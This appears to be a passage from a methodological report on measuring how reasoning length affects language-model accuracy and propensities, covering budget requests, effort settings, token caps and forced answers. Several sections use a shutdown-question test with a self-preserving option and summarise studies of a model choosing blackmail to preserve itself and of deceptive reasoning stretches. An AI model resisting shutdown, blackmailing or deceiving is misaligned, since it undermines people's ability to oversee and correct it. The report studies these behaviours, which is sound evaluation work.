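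Even in a same-plan pair, the model determines which trace becomes long. One trace may be longer because the model made a mistake, noticed it, and redid the step. Wang and Reid addressed this in a separate experiment. They rewrote traces into concise and wordy versions with the same content, blanked out the numbers, and had a model complete the answer. The wordy version typically did 1 to 4 percentage points better when the language-model judge did the matching. In a related test on six models, padding a concise trace with irrelevant text changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points, while real reasoning of about the same length did 2 to 25 points better than the padding. These experiments set the length directly, but the model has to continue from text it would not have produced. In a pilot test of whether the model would have produced the wordy rewrites, all 335 failed at the first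 token.

### When the plan is part of the effect

Same-plan pairing removes most of the confounding between runs, because it no longer compares runs that take different approaches. But it also excludes any real effect that longer reasoning has by changing the plan. A model that reasons for longer may switch from a failing approach to a better one, or it may abandon a good approach.

Suppose a problem has a good approach, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and a poor one, which does so 30% of the time. With 1,000 tokens, half of the runs end up on the good approach. With 4,000 tokens, 80% do, because the model has time to abandon the poor one. If length makes no difference within either approach, accuracy rises from 60% to 78%, but comparing pairs of answers that use the same approach will show no effect. If the extra tokens also cause slips that lower accuracy by 5 points within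 each approach, the same comparison will show a 5-point drop, even though overall accuracy rises by 13 points.

The plan here is a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to effect. Epidemiologists have long known that adjusting for a mediator can distort an estimate, but they often assume that the distortion only makes effects look smaller. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand et al., 2026) shows that it can go in any direction. In the paper's simulated data, higher education raises women's risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall. Education lowers the risk by reducing smoking but raises it in other ways. Adjusting for smoking removes only the protective part, which increases the estimate to 13 points. Matching people on smoking would cause the same problem.

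Smit and colleagues also discuss a similar situation, in which a researcher wants to adjust for something that came before the exposure but has only a later measurement of it, which the exposure may have changed. Adjusting for the later measurement removes some confounding but adds new bias, so it is worthwhile only if it removes more bias than it adds. Here, the plan at the start of a trace is a confounder, since some approaches take longer than others. But the judges read finished traces, and by then the extra reasoning may have changed the plan.

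There is some evidence that a wrong turn makes later steps worse, and is not just a sign that the run was already going badly. Feng and colleagues took incorrect traces from two models, deleted an abandoned line of reasoning, and had the model continue from the shortened text. Its chance of reaching the right answer was roughly 8 to 14 percentage points higher than when the abandoned part was left in. For DeepSeek-R1, deleting the last abandoned branch raised that chance from 9.7% to 23.8%. If longer reasoning produces more wrong turns, then some of the harm from length comes from those turns, and a method that discards every run with a different approach will miss it.

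*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* distinguishes the total effect from the "controlled direct effect", which is the effect that remains when the mediator doesn't vary. Same-plan pairing is meant to estimate something like a controlled direct effect, but someone deciding how much reasoning to allow usually wants to know the total effect.

| Method | What short and long responses have in common | What the researcher learns |
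|---|---|---|
| Ranking or standardizing within a question | The model and the question | How well length predicts the answer once the question is known |
| Same-plan pairing | Also the approach in the finished trace | Whether a longer version of the same approach does better |
| Setting the length of otherwise identical runs | Everything up to the point where the lengths diverge | How the answer changes with more reasoning, including through a change of plan |

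No way of sorting natural responses will reproduce the ideal experiment described in the last row. Wang and Reid's result is good evidence against the idea that extra tokens are harmful in themselves, but it is much weaker evidence on whether a model would do better if it were allowed to reason for longer.

### What is the "same plan" in a moral choice?

Ranking is easy to apply to a propensity test. A researcher could ask the shutdown question 64 times, sort the responses by length, and compare how often the short and long ones choose (B), the self-preserving answer. Doing this for many such questions would remove differences in wording and subject. Only questions on which the model sometimes chooses (A) and sometimes (B) would be informative. The model's suspicion that it is being tested would remain a confounder, since it varies between runs on the same question.

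Pairing by plan is much harder to apply to the shutdown question. In arithmetic, two traces can perform the same operations and still disagree because one contains a slip. The shutdown question has nothing quite like a slip. If two traces both weigh the users' interests against the model's continuation, and both give the users more weight, they will almost certainly both choose (A). A strict judge who requires the same considerations with the same weights will therefore keep only pairs that agree, and the estimated effect of length will be zero whatever the true effect is. A lenient judge who requires only the same topics will keep pairs that differ in the weights that decided the answer.

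Strategic choices have the same problem. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which a model can blackmail someone, apparently to preserve itself. They took traces that ended in blackmail, removed a sentence, and had the model continue many times from that point. They then looked at the continuations in which the sentence's content never came back. Removing a sentence that proposed a course of action had a notably large effect on the outcome, and these are the sentences in which the model commits itself to blackmail. Removing a statement about self-preservation made almost no difference. Matching traces by their plans therefore largely matches them on whether the model commits blackmail, while traces matched by remarks about survival may have nothing in common that affects the outcome.

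One could instead define a plan by its kind of moral reasoning, such as reasoning from duties or from consequences. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had a language model score each step of moral reasoning against five ethical theories. The dominant theory changed in 55% to 58% of transitions between steps, and only 16% to 18% of traces kept the same one throughout. Some of this switching comes from the prompt, which prescribed four steps and called for several perspectives in one of them. The dominant theory also often led by only a few points. Still, five theories and four steps allow 625 possible sequences, and few pairs of traces would match exactly.

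Forcing the model to use a single theory would make matching easy, but it would also change the behavior under study. When Huang and colleagues did this with a step-by-step prompt, average accuracy on moral judgments fell from 60.8% to 53.4%.

Longer reasoning may affect some propensities mainly by letting the model change its mind. In the forced answers from *Think Before You Lie*, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, switched between leaning honest and leaning deceptive along the trace, but its deceptive stretches were shorter than its honest ones and ended in a switch more often. More reasoning could make such a model more honest by giving it more chances to leave a deceptive stretch. Same-plan pairing would discard the pairs in which that happened.

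Macar and colleagues used resampling to measure the influence of individual sentences, but it could also offer a compromise for studying length. A researcher could keep the beginning of a trace, have the model continue from there many times, and rank the continuations by length. The continuations would all share the text before the cut, including any early remark that the question might be a test, and the model could still switch answers after it. But if the cut comes too early, most of the confusion will arise after it, and if it comes too late, the model will already have chosen. There may be no good place to cut if the model settles on (A) or (B) in its first few sentences.

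## What do budget instructions and effort settings really change?

A researcher can ask a model for a certain amount of reasoning, through an instruction in the prompt or a provider's effort setting, instead of sorting its natural responses by length. The researcher assigns these requests at random, so they can't depend on how hard the question is or on whether a run goes off track. But models follow the requests loosely, and a request can change the answer in ways that have nothing to do with length.

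### How closely models follow a requested length

Muennighoff and colleagues tried three kinds of instruction on their 30 competition problems. One gave an upper limit in tokens, another gave an upper limit in steps of about 100 tokens each, and the last simply told the model to think for a short or a long time. They scored each kind by how often the amount of reasoning stayed within its limits:

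$$C = \frac{k}{n}.$$

Here $C$ is the control score, $n$ is the number of test runs, and $k$ is the number of those runs whose thinking-token count stayed between the preset minimum and maximum. Usually there was only a maximum. Token instructions scored 40% (five runs), step instructions 60% (five runs) and the general instruction 50% (two runs), all very small samples. A hard cap scores 100% because the software enforces it.

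The token instruction failed because the model couldn't reliably count its own tokens, even after being trained to. The step instruction failed because the model wrote longer steps when it was allowed fewer of them, so the total length stayed about the same.

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) asked two Qwen3 models to solve grade-school math problems within 256, 512 or 1,024 thinking tokens and averaged the results over five random seeds.

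| Model | Requested | Realized | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | 96.7% |

Both models overshot the smallest budget and stayed well under the largest. Verma concludes that they drift toward a length determined by the problem, and that requesting more reasoning changed neither the length nor the answer. The claim about length is too strong, since Qwen3-8B wrote 70% more when asked for four times as much. The model complied poorly, but an experiment could still use that change in length.

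The control score from s1 can fail to show how much a model's reasoning length responds to the request. With upper limits only, Qwen3-8B would score 33%, because it kept to one limit out of three, and Qwen3-30B-A3B would score 67%. Yet the larger model responded less to the request, since its reasoning grew by only 42%. A model that always wrote 200 tokens, whatever the request, would score 100%.

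### Requests that don't change the length at all

In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs for simulated robots and then improve them after feedback. In two conditions, labeled "high" and "low", they gave Claude Opus 5 thinking budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per request. The median session for a first program used 17,800 thinking tokens under the high budget and 18,600 under the low one.

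Chen and colleagues explain that the budget applied to each request separately, and that a single turn used only about 400 tokens, far below either limit. Another possible explanation is that the model never received either limit. Chen and colleagues set the budgets through a configuration variable in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and NUI Lab's *Claude Code token & thinking limits* (2026) reports that Claude Code ignores that variable on Opus 4.7 and later models.

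The first programs succeeded on 57% of test objects in the low condition and 41% in the high one. Plotting these results by label would misleadingly suggest inverse scaling of 16 percentage points, even though sessions in the two conditions reasoned for about the same length. Chen and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating the two conditions as repeated samples of one model.

Switching on thinking may also produce no reasoning. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (2026) reports that an Opus model with thinking switched on used zero reasoning tokens in all twelve logged runs while answering questions about manufacturing data. A Sonnet model with a budget of 8,192 tokens used 200 to 600 per task. A comparison of Opus "with thinking" and "without thinking" on these tasks would have had no reasoning in either condition.

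Effort settings can have just as little effect. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, two open-weight models from OpenAI, at low, medium and high effort. They used six tasks with human response times from earlier studies, including arithmetic, syllogisms and judgments about causes. They asked whether the models' traces get longer on the same problems that take people longer, and whether this match depends on the effort setting.

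On arithmetic, the average reasoning trace was about as long at high effort as at low effort. The effort setting made more difference on tasks that needed longer traces, but the change was still small compared with the differences between tasks. The correlation between trace length and human response times also hardly changed, averaging 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high on a transformed scale. The statistical tests were inconclusive because they compared only twelve pairs of values (two models on six tasks).

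Hu and Wang infer that effort sets an upper limit on reasoning, while the amount a model spends on each problem depends on what it learned in training. This would explain the arithmetic result, because a short trace never reaches the limit. But they also write that if effort doesn't change trace length, the lack of an effect on the match with people is uninformative. By that standard, the arithmetic results show only that asking for more reasoning made no difference, and whether more reasoning would have mattered remains unknown.

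The ceiling may apply only to these models and to fairly easy tasks. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) varied the thinking level of several Gemini models on problems about diagrams. At higher levels, the models used more tokens and could handle problems with much larger numerical answers. Anthropic likewise describes effort as changing how much Claude thinks about the same problem, which suggests that the setting does more than impose an upper limit.

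### The controls on current models

On the newest models from the large providers, researchers generally can't request a specific number of thinking tokens. Some older Claude models accept a budget of at least 1,024 tokens. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes this budget as a target rather than a strict cap and notes that the model may stop well before reaching it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 still take a numeric budget, and so do the two 4.6 models, although Anthropic has deprecated it there. From version 4.7 on, including Opus 5, setting a numeric budget returns an error. The only strict limit left is on total output.

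OpenAI's reasoning models take a named effort level, according to the documentation of Docker, whose software passes such settings on to several providers. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol at the "xhigh" level. Google's Gemini 2.5 accepted numeric budgets, but Gemini 3 replaced them with named levels.

Users can still give Claude agents one kind of numeric budget. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature that tells the model how many tokens it has for an entire job, including tool calls and their results. The model sees a running countdown and is supposed to finish gracefully as the budget runs out. The budget is advisory, and it doesn't set a separate amount for reasoning. The feature would also be an awkward way to control length in a test of self-preservation, because the countdown itself may make the model think about coming to an end.

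A named effort level doesn't set a fixed length of reasoning. Anthropic warns that the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 are calibrated differently from those of Sonnet 5, so the same level produces a different amount of thinking. Two models tested at "medium" may therefore reason for very different lengths. Researchers can still measure the actual length, at least on Claude models, because Anthropic reports how many thinking tokens the model used, even though it returns only a summary of the reasoning.

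Changing the effort level can alter how often the model reasons as well as how long. A Claude model thinks on every request when given a numeric budget, but with an effort level it may skip thinking on some requests. An average of 300 reasoning tokens at low effort could therefore mean that every response has about 300, or that 70% have none and the rest have 1,000. These two cases could produce quite different behavior.

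### What else a request changes

An instruction to use every available token, such as the one Gema and colleagues gave, also gives the model information about the person asking. On the shutdown question, the model might infer that the question is harder than it looks, that the obvious answer is wrong, or that the conversation is a test. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. People in experiments pick up on what the experimenter seems to want, and models trained on human writing and feedback could plausibly do the same.

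Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to encourage thinking on a particular message, but warns that the effect of such phrases can depend on their exact wording. "Think hard" and "think for 4,000 tokens" might produce traces of the same length with rather different contents, since only the first implies that the question deserves care.

The step instructions in s1 show that a request can reorganize reasoning without much change in its length. The model divided its reasoning into more or fewer steps but wrote about the same amount in total. If its answers had changed as a result, length could not have been the reason.

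An effort setting can also change the text a model reads, even though the researcher doesn't add a sentence to the prompt. On Claude models, Anthropic's system writes the effort level into that text, as it did with the older numeric budgets. The model must have learned in training what each level means, and it may have learned other habits along with it. From the outside, a researcher can't tell whether low effort just gives the model less time to think or puts it in a mode that training shaped differently.

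Some of these other habits are documented. Anthropic says effort affects every token in the response, including tool calls. At lower levels the model tends to make fewer calls and to act without explaining itself first, while at higher levels it may explain its plan before acting. In long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check or stop early at low effort. In a test where an agent chooses between a safe and a harmful tool, making fewer calls gives it fewer chances to choose the harmful one, but skipping checks could make harmful choices more likely. Both effects would change the measured propensity regardless of how long the model reasoned before it chose.

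Turning thinking off is the most drastic request, and it often changes the prompt as well. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) separates the two changes for a group of open models that answer questions about images and video. It compares each model's answers under two conditions in which the model wrote no reasoning. In one, thinking was switched off. In the other, the model received its thinking prompt, but the trace was cut to zero tokens.

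The two prompts are identical for some of the models. For Qwen3.8-27B, the thinking prompt adds a line that sets the reasoning effort, and for the Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma models it adds a flag that turns thinking on. These models scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the thinking prompt, even though the amount of reasoning was the same. The drop may partly come from the mismatch between a prompt that calls for thinking and a trace that is empty. Whatever the cause, comparing "off" with a short trace would have mixed this loss with the effect of the reasoning.

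Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, with thinking disabled, occasionally writes a tool call as plain text instead of making it. In those cases, a program that scores an agent by its tool calls would record that the agent did nothing.

### What a randomized request identifies

Say a researcher asks a model the shutdown question 2,000 times. A randomly chosen half of the prompts request short reasoning and the other half request long reasoning. Realized length averages 900 tokens in the first group and 3,900 in the second, and the share of self-preserving answers, (B), is 40% in the first and 46% in the second. Let $Z$ be 1 for the long request and 0 for the short one, and let $Y$ be 1 when the model chooses (B). The effect of the request is

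$$E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0] = 0.46 - 0.40 = 0.06,$$

or 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

The difference in average outcomes between prompts randomly assigned the long request and the other prompts measures a causal effect of the request, even if the model complied poorly. Because assignment was random, the two groups differ systematically only in the request and its consequences. Researchers use the same logic in clinical trials when they compare patients by assigned treatment, whether or not the patients took it. Statisticians call the result the intention-to-treat effect. It applies only to the model, wording and questions tested, but for those it requires no assumption about how the request works.

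Randomly assigning budgets or effort settings removes confounding, but dropping responses afterward can bring it back. Whether a response stays within its budget depends on the question and the run. In Verma's test, Qwen3-8B exceeded the 256-token budget on 82.5% of problems. The other 17.5% are probably the ones it found easiest, so analyzing only those would reintroduce confounding by difficulty. Leaving out failed calls can cause the same problem. In *Seeing vs. Counting*, 23% of one Gemini model's calls at the high thinking level, in the version of the task with images, returned an answer only when the researchers ran them again. If long traces are more likely to fail in this way, excluding the failures removes long traces mainly from the high-thinking group.

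The effect of a request is more interesting in itself if people will actually use that request. A safety team choosing an effort level for a product wants to know everything the level changes, including tool calls, so the changes in the previous section are part of the answer. Hardly any users will write an instruction in capital letters to use all thinking tokens, so its effect matters mainly as evidence about reasoning length. Drawing conclusions about length from that effect requires a further assumption.

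### From the request to the length

To estimate an effect per token, the researcher can divide the change in behavior by the change in realized length:

$$\frac{E[Y \mid Z=1] - E[Y \mid Z=0]}{E[L \mid Z=1] - E[L \mid Z=0]} = \frac{0.46 - 0.40}{3{,}900 - 900} = \frac{0.06}{3{,}000}.$$

The result is 2 percentage points per 1,000 tokens. This is the simplest kind of instrumental-variable estimate, with the random request as the instrument. It avoids the confounding in natural-length data because it never compares long and short traces within the same group.

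The ratio measures the effect of length only if the request for more reasoning changes behavior through length alone and doesn't shorten any responses. If length matters more in some responses than in others, the ratio gives the most weight to the responses that the request lengthened most. For example, a model might reason much longer on questions where its answer is uncertain and no longer on the rest. The 2 points would then apply only to those uncertain questions, and only over roughly the range of lengths that the two requests produced.

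The artifacts break the condition that the request acts through length alone. Let $d$ be the direct effect of the wording, the change in behavior it would cause even if the length stayed the same. If the two effects add up, the 6 points are $d$ plus the effect of 3,000 more tokens, so the same data fit very different accounts of what reasoning does.

| Direct effect of the wording ($d$) | What is left for the extra 3,000 tokens | True effect per 1,000 tokens |
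|---|---|---|
| None | +6 points | +2 points |
| +6 points | None | None |
| +9 points | −3 points | −1 point |
| −3 points | +9 points | +3 points |

The third row could arise if the instruction made the shutdown seem serious, prompting more objections, while the additional reasoning made the model somewhat calmer. The fourth could arise if the instruction made the model suspect a test and give the answer that testers seem to want. The ratio is 2 points per 1,000 tokens in every row, so collecting more responses wouldn't distinguish between the rows.

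Poor compliance makes this worse, because the ratio contains an error equal to the direct effect $d$ divided by the change in length. If reasoning grows by 3,000 tokens, a direct effect of 1 point adds only a third of a point per 1,000 tokens to the ratio. In Verma's test, Qwen3-8B's reasoning grew by 302 tokens between the smallest and largest budgets, so the same direct effect would add 3.3 points per 1,000 tokens.

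Dividing by a small change in length also magnifies random noise. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 2.7 points between those two budgets, which Verma attributes to variation between seeds. Dividing by 302 tokens turns that drop into an apparent loss of 9 points per 1,000 tokens. With the robotics budgets, the "low" sessions had the higher success rate and used slightly more thinking tokens, so the ratio is a gain of about 20 points per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, 5,000 more tokens would raise the success rate from 0 to 100%. When a request barely changes the length, researchers can still report the request's effect, but the ratio is close to meaningless.

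A partial check is to word the request in several ways. If each wording acts through length alone, and all of them cover a similar range of lengths, their ratios should roughly agree. Muennighoff and colleagues report a slope for each method, which averages such ratios over pairs of runs. The slope was −24 for token instructions, 3 for step instructions and 25 for the general instruction to think for a short or a long time. Some of this spread must be noise, since there were only 30 problems and the general instruction had just two runs. But because the slopes have opposite signs, none of them can safely be treated as the effect of longer reasoning. Even if they agreed, they might not isolate that effect, because every wording that asks for more thought may carry the same hint that the question deserves it.

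*S1Arena-MM* avoids such hints within its thinking condition by never telling the model its budget. The prompt stays the same for every length above zero, and the software cuts the trace. This makes the length much easier to set, but some traces end before the model has finished reasoning.

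## What happens when reasoning is cut off at a token cap?

The invented example with on-track and off-track runs didn't include the accuracy of off-track runs at 1,000 tokens. A hard cap can provide this measurement, because the researcher stops every run at 1,000 tokens, whether it is on track or not, and makes the model answer.

When a token cap cuts off a model's reasoning, its answer may differ from the one it would have given if it had stopped on its own. The results also depend heavily on how the researcher handles unfinished runs.

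### How to force an answer

Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, used this procedure on three small open-weight models:

1. Let the model reason until it finishes or reaches the limit. If it finishes, leave the response as it is.
2. If it reaches the limit without an answer, keep the unfinished trace and add the end-of-thinking token.
3. Add an answer cue, meaning the opening words of an answer, such as "Final Answer:".
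4. Let the model continue briefly, and read the answer from what it writes.

The token limit for the last step was 120 for a competition math problem, 16 for a multiple-choice question and 1,024 for a computer program. A high limit could let the model continue reasoning inside its answer.

The method goes back to "early answering", which Lanham and colleagues used in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) to test whether a model's final answer depended on its written reasoning. They cut off the reasoning at successive points and asked for an answer each time.

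Adding the end-of-thinking token requires write access to the model's response, which researchers often have only for open-weight models. Instructing the model to stop works less well. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple*, found that four models kept reasoning despite a hint or instruction at the end of the cut-off text. Replacing the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) with a demand for a direct answer stopped three of them. The fourth, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, kept reasoning, and Wu left it out. Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, capped the same model's reasoning by inserting the token.

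### What to do with unfinished runs

A researcher can also stop the model at the token cap without asking it for an answer. Many runs then contain no answer, and the researcher must either count them as failures or drop them. That choice can reverse the slope of the graph. Figures from Zavidnyi and colleagues show this for Qwen3.5-4B on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

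| Token limit | Unfinished runs | Accuracy if they count as failures | Accuracy if the researcher drops them | Accuracy with forced answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 96% | 4% | 96% | 60% |
| 8,000 | 67% | 31% | 95% | 67% |
| 16,000 | 17% | 70% | 83% | 76% |
| 32,000 | 0.5% | 78% | 79% | 77% |

(The column for dropped runs is the share of correct runs divided by the share of finished ones.)

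When unfinished runs count as failures, accuracy rises by 74 points as the token cap increases. It starts at 4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because hardly any runs had reached an answer. With forced answers, accuracy rises by only 17 points. When the researcher drops unfinished runs, accuracy falls by about 17 points, which looks like inverse scaling. Like rejection sampling in s1, dropping them keeps only the short runs, which here are mostly on questions the model finds easy.

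Additional reasoning can still greatly improve accuracy when the model is forced to answer at the cap. On competition math, the same model's accuracy with forced answers rose from 9% at 4,000 tokens to 69% at 32,000.

Unfinished runs can also make a longer limit look harmful. In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) tested several compressed versions of Qwen3-1.7B, which store each weight in roughly two to four bits instead of 16. Compression can damage a model so that it loops and never finishes its reasoning trace. The researchers forced answers on the math set MATH-500 at limits from 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, and also ran the models with a 32,000-token limit and no forced answer.

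| Version of the model | Runs that finish within 32,000 tokens | Forced at 1,000 | Forced at 4,000 | Forced at 16,000 | 32,000, not forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 99% | 74.2% | 82.4% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
| ThinkBit, 0.52 GB | 86% | 40.6% | 43.4% | 41.0% | 39.0% |
| Q2_K, a widely available compression | 56% | 41.4% | 43.2% | 41.4% | 27.8% |
| Baseline without most of ThinkBit's steps | 55% | 33.6% | 36.6% | 28.8% | 26.6% |

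(The shares of finished runs come from a separate test on the same problems, with random sampling.)

The Q2_K version was much more accurate with 1,000 tokens and a forced answer than with 32,000 tokens and no forced answer. Its accuracy hardly changed between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, where answers were always forced, so most of the drop at 32,000 probably comes from runs that never produced an answer. The scoring also affects which compression looks best, since the ThinkBit version beat Q2_K by 11 points without forced answers but was about equal to it with them.

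The baseline in the last row is different. Its accuracy fell by almost 8 points between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, with forced answers at both limits, so the scoring can't explain the drop. Perhaps some runs had a usable answer early and lost it during thousands of tokens of repetition. A damaged model of this size is weak evidence about how reasoning affects undamaged models, but the example shows that forcing answers can remove false signs of harm and also reveal real harm.

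### Why capped curves usually rise

Wu tested s1 and three other models under token caps on the 30 competition problems that Muennighoff and colleagues had used. The lowest cap for each model was between 256 and 512 tokens, and the highest was a length that the model exceeded in fewer than 10% of cases. Accuracy rose with the cap for all four models, including two not trained on long reasoning traces.

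Wu's explanation is that problems need different amounts of reasoning, so each lower cap interrupts the model on some problems it would otherwise have solved. The two models without long-reasoning training began losing correct answers once the cap was about 100 tokens below what they needed. The s1 model sometimes still answered correctly with only a third of its trace, probably because long traces often reach the answer early and then repeat or check it.

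Let $F(B)$ be the share of runs that finish by themselves under a cap of $B$ tokens. Accuracy at that cap is then

$$A(B) = F(B)\,a_{\text{finished}}(B) + \bigl(1 - F(B)\bigr)\,a_{\text{forced}}(B),$$

where the two $a$ terms are the accuracy of finished runs and of forced answers. Raising the cap can only increase $F(B)$. If finished runs are more accurate than interrupted ones, the curve will tend to rise, and much of its shape will reflect how many problems the model had time to finish.

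The rise is still a causal effect, because stopping the model earlier makes its answers worse. But the highest cap in Wu's test was close to the models' natural length, so the curves can't show whether reasoning beyond that length would help.

The formula also shows why analyzing the forced answers on their own is risky. In the GPQA results, about 59% of the forced answers were correct at a limit of 4,000 tokens, but only about 37% at 16,000. The model had finished most of the easier questions before reaching 16,000 tokens, so the forced answers at that limit came mainly from hard ones, and the drop doesn't mean the model became worse at answering. Analyzing only the runs that hit the cap brings back the confounding by difficulty that the cap was supposed to remove.

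### Using a small budget differently

The model isn't told about the token cap, so under a small cap it may use all of its tokens on the opening of a long trace. A low score therefore doesn't show that the task needs more tokens than the cap allows.

Ma and colleagues compared ordinary thinking with an empty-thinking prompt, using a token cap and a forced answer for both. The prompt started the model's response with a finished thinking section containing only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and the model then went straight to its solution. With a budget of about 700 tokens, the empty-thinking prompt gave 51.3% accuracy on a set of competition math problems, against 28.9% for ordinary thinking. With around 3,500 tokens, ordinary thinking did better on a single attempt.

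By skipping the thinking section, the model could solve many problems within 700 tokens that it failed when the researchers cut off its usual reasoning at that length. On programming problems, however, ordinary thinking did better even at low budgets. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because skipping the thinking section saved few tokens there.

A model with an empty thinking section can still reason in its visible answer. In these tests, the model wrote a step-by-step solution there. Counting only the tokens in the reasoning trace would give zero for such a response. On the shutdown question, a model with an empty trace could likewise reason through the choice in its answer before choosing a letter, unless the researcher allows only the letter.

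### Models trained under a cap

Developers often set a token cap during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for correct answers, because long traces take a lot of compute. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that such a cap can keep a model's reasoning short even after the cap is raised. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on math problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens and gave no reward to runs that reached the limit without an answer. On competition problems, the trained model was 34.8 percentage points more accurate than the original when both had 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points less accurate when both had 64,000. At the larger limit, its responses averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the original. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

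Comparing the models at only one of the two token limits would give a misleading ranking. Most of the trained model's advantage at 4,000 tokens seems to come from learning to reach the right answer in fewer tokens. The original model never finished a competition problem within that limit, but forcing it to answer raised its accuracy by only 8.9 points.

Zavidnyi and colleagues also tested whether the trained model was simply stopping too soon. They removed its end-of-thinking token and its answer, added "Wait", and had it continue, up to four times. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens on average. Its accuracy didn't change on competition math but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 points on programming. The extra reasoning did not restore the original model's large-budget performance.

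The effect also appeared without reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the researchers trained the original model to imitate its own correct solutions. Training on solutions that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens raised accuracy with a 64,000-token limit by 4.3 points. Training on longer solutions that the researchers had cut at 4,096 tokens and completed with a correct forced answer lowered it by 38.4 points.

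A model trained under a 4,000-token cap would rarely reach a test limit of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens, so its behavior would look about the same at both. The resulting flat curve would not show that longer reasoning has no effect on the behavior, because the model would have reasoned for about as long under either limit.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Output limits were central to a 2025 dispute about what reasoning models can do. The models are long out of date, but the dispute shows how hard it can be to tell whether a limit affected a result.

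In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, and the models had to write out every one. Beyond a certain size, around eight disks for this puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero. The reasoning traces grew longer with puzzle size up to about that point and then became shorter.

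Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and most responses ended well short of that. Giving the models the solution algorithm didn't help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the collapse came largely from constraints on output. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution takes roughly

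$$T(n) \approx 10\,(2^n - 1)$$

tokens. That is about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so a 64,000-token limit makes 13 disks impossible. But nine disks need only about 5,100 tokens. The limit can't directly explain a collapse at eight or nine disks, and a revised version of Lawsen's paper concedes that most models failed well before they could have run out of room.

The revised paper argues instead that the models ended their outputs themselves. It quotes one output that broke off "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later called the paper, which Claude Opus partly wrote, a joke full of errors.

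Chan (2025) provides better support for the argument about stopping, having repeated the Tower of Hanoi test in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote out a wrong solution without working through it. Lawsen and Chan also objected to another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river. It has no solution with six or more pairs and the stated boat size of three, so every attempt would count as a failure.

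In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 on the 12-disk Tower of Hanoi, but got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks. This seems to count against the critics, since the model failed too early to have run out of tokens. But it could also have failed early if it treated the full task as too long and listed moves with little reasoning.

Later tests reduced the role of output length but did not settle the question. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had a model solve the puzzle in stages, with each request covering only some of the moves. Tokens per request still rose with difficulty while the model could solve the puzzle, and fell when it no longer could. The paper warns against using the total token count, because a run that fails at the first stage uses few tokens however hard the puzzle is. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language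 Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested puzzles with up to eight disks and a budget of 30,000 tokens, and reports that token limits were not the main constraint.

A hard output limit therefore explains failures only on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Near the puzzle size where accuracy collapsed, some models probably gave up on a long, tedious task, and some may have been unable to carry it out accurately. Checking that few runs hit the cap is useful, but it doesn't rule out an effect of the cap, since a model may shorten its work because it expects a limit.

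### What a cap does to a propensity test

Suppose a researcher caps reasoning on the shutdown question at 256 tokens. In some runs, the model first lists reasons to object to being unplugged and then responds to them. If the cap cuts it off before the responses, the letter it is forced to give reflects a provisional inclination based on half an argument. Tracking that inclination through a trace can be informative, and *Think Before You Lie* used forced answers to do this. But a forced answer doesn't show how the model behaves when its reasoning is short without being cut off. At a low effort setting, a model would more likely write a short, complete argument than the first 256 tokens of a long one.

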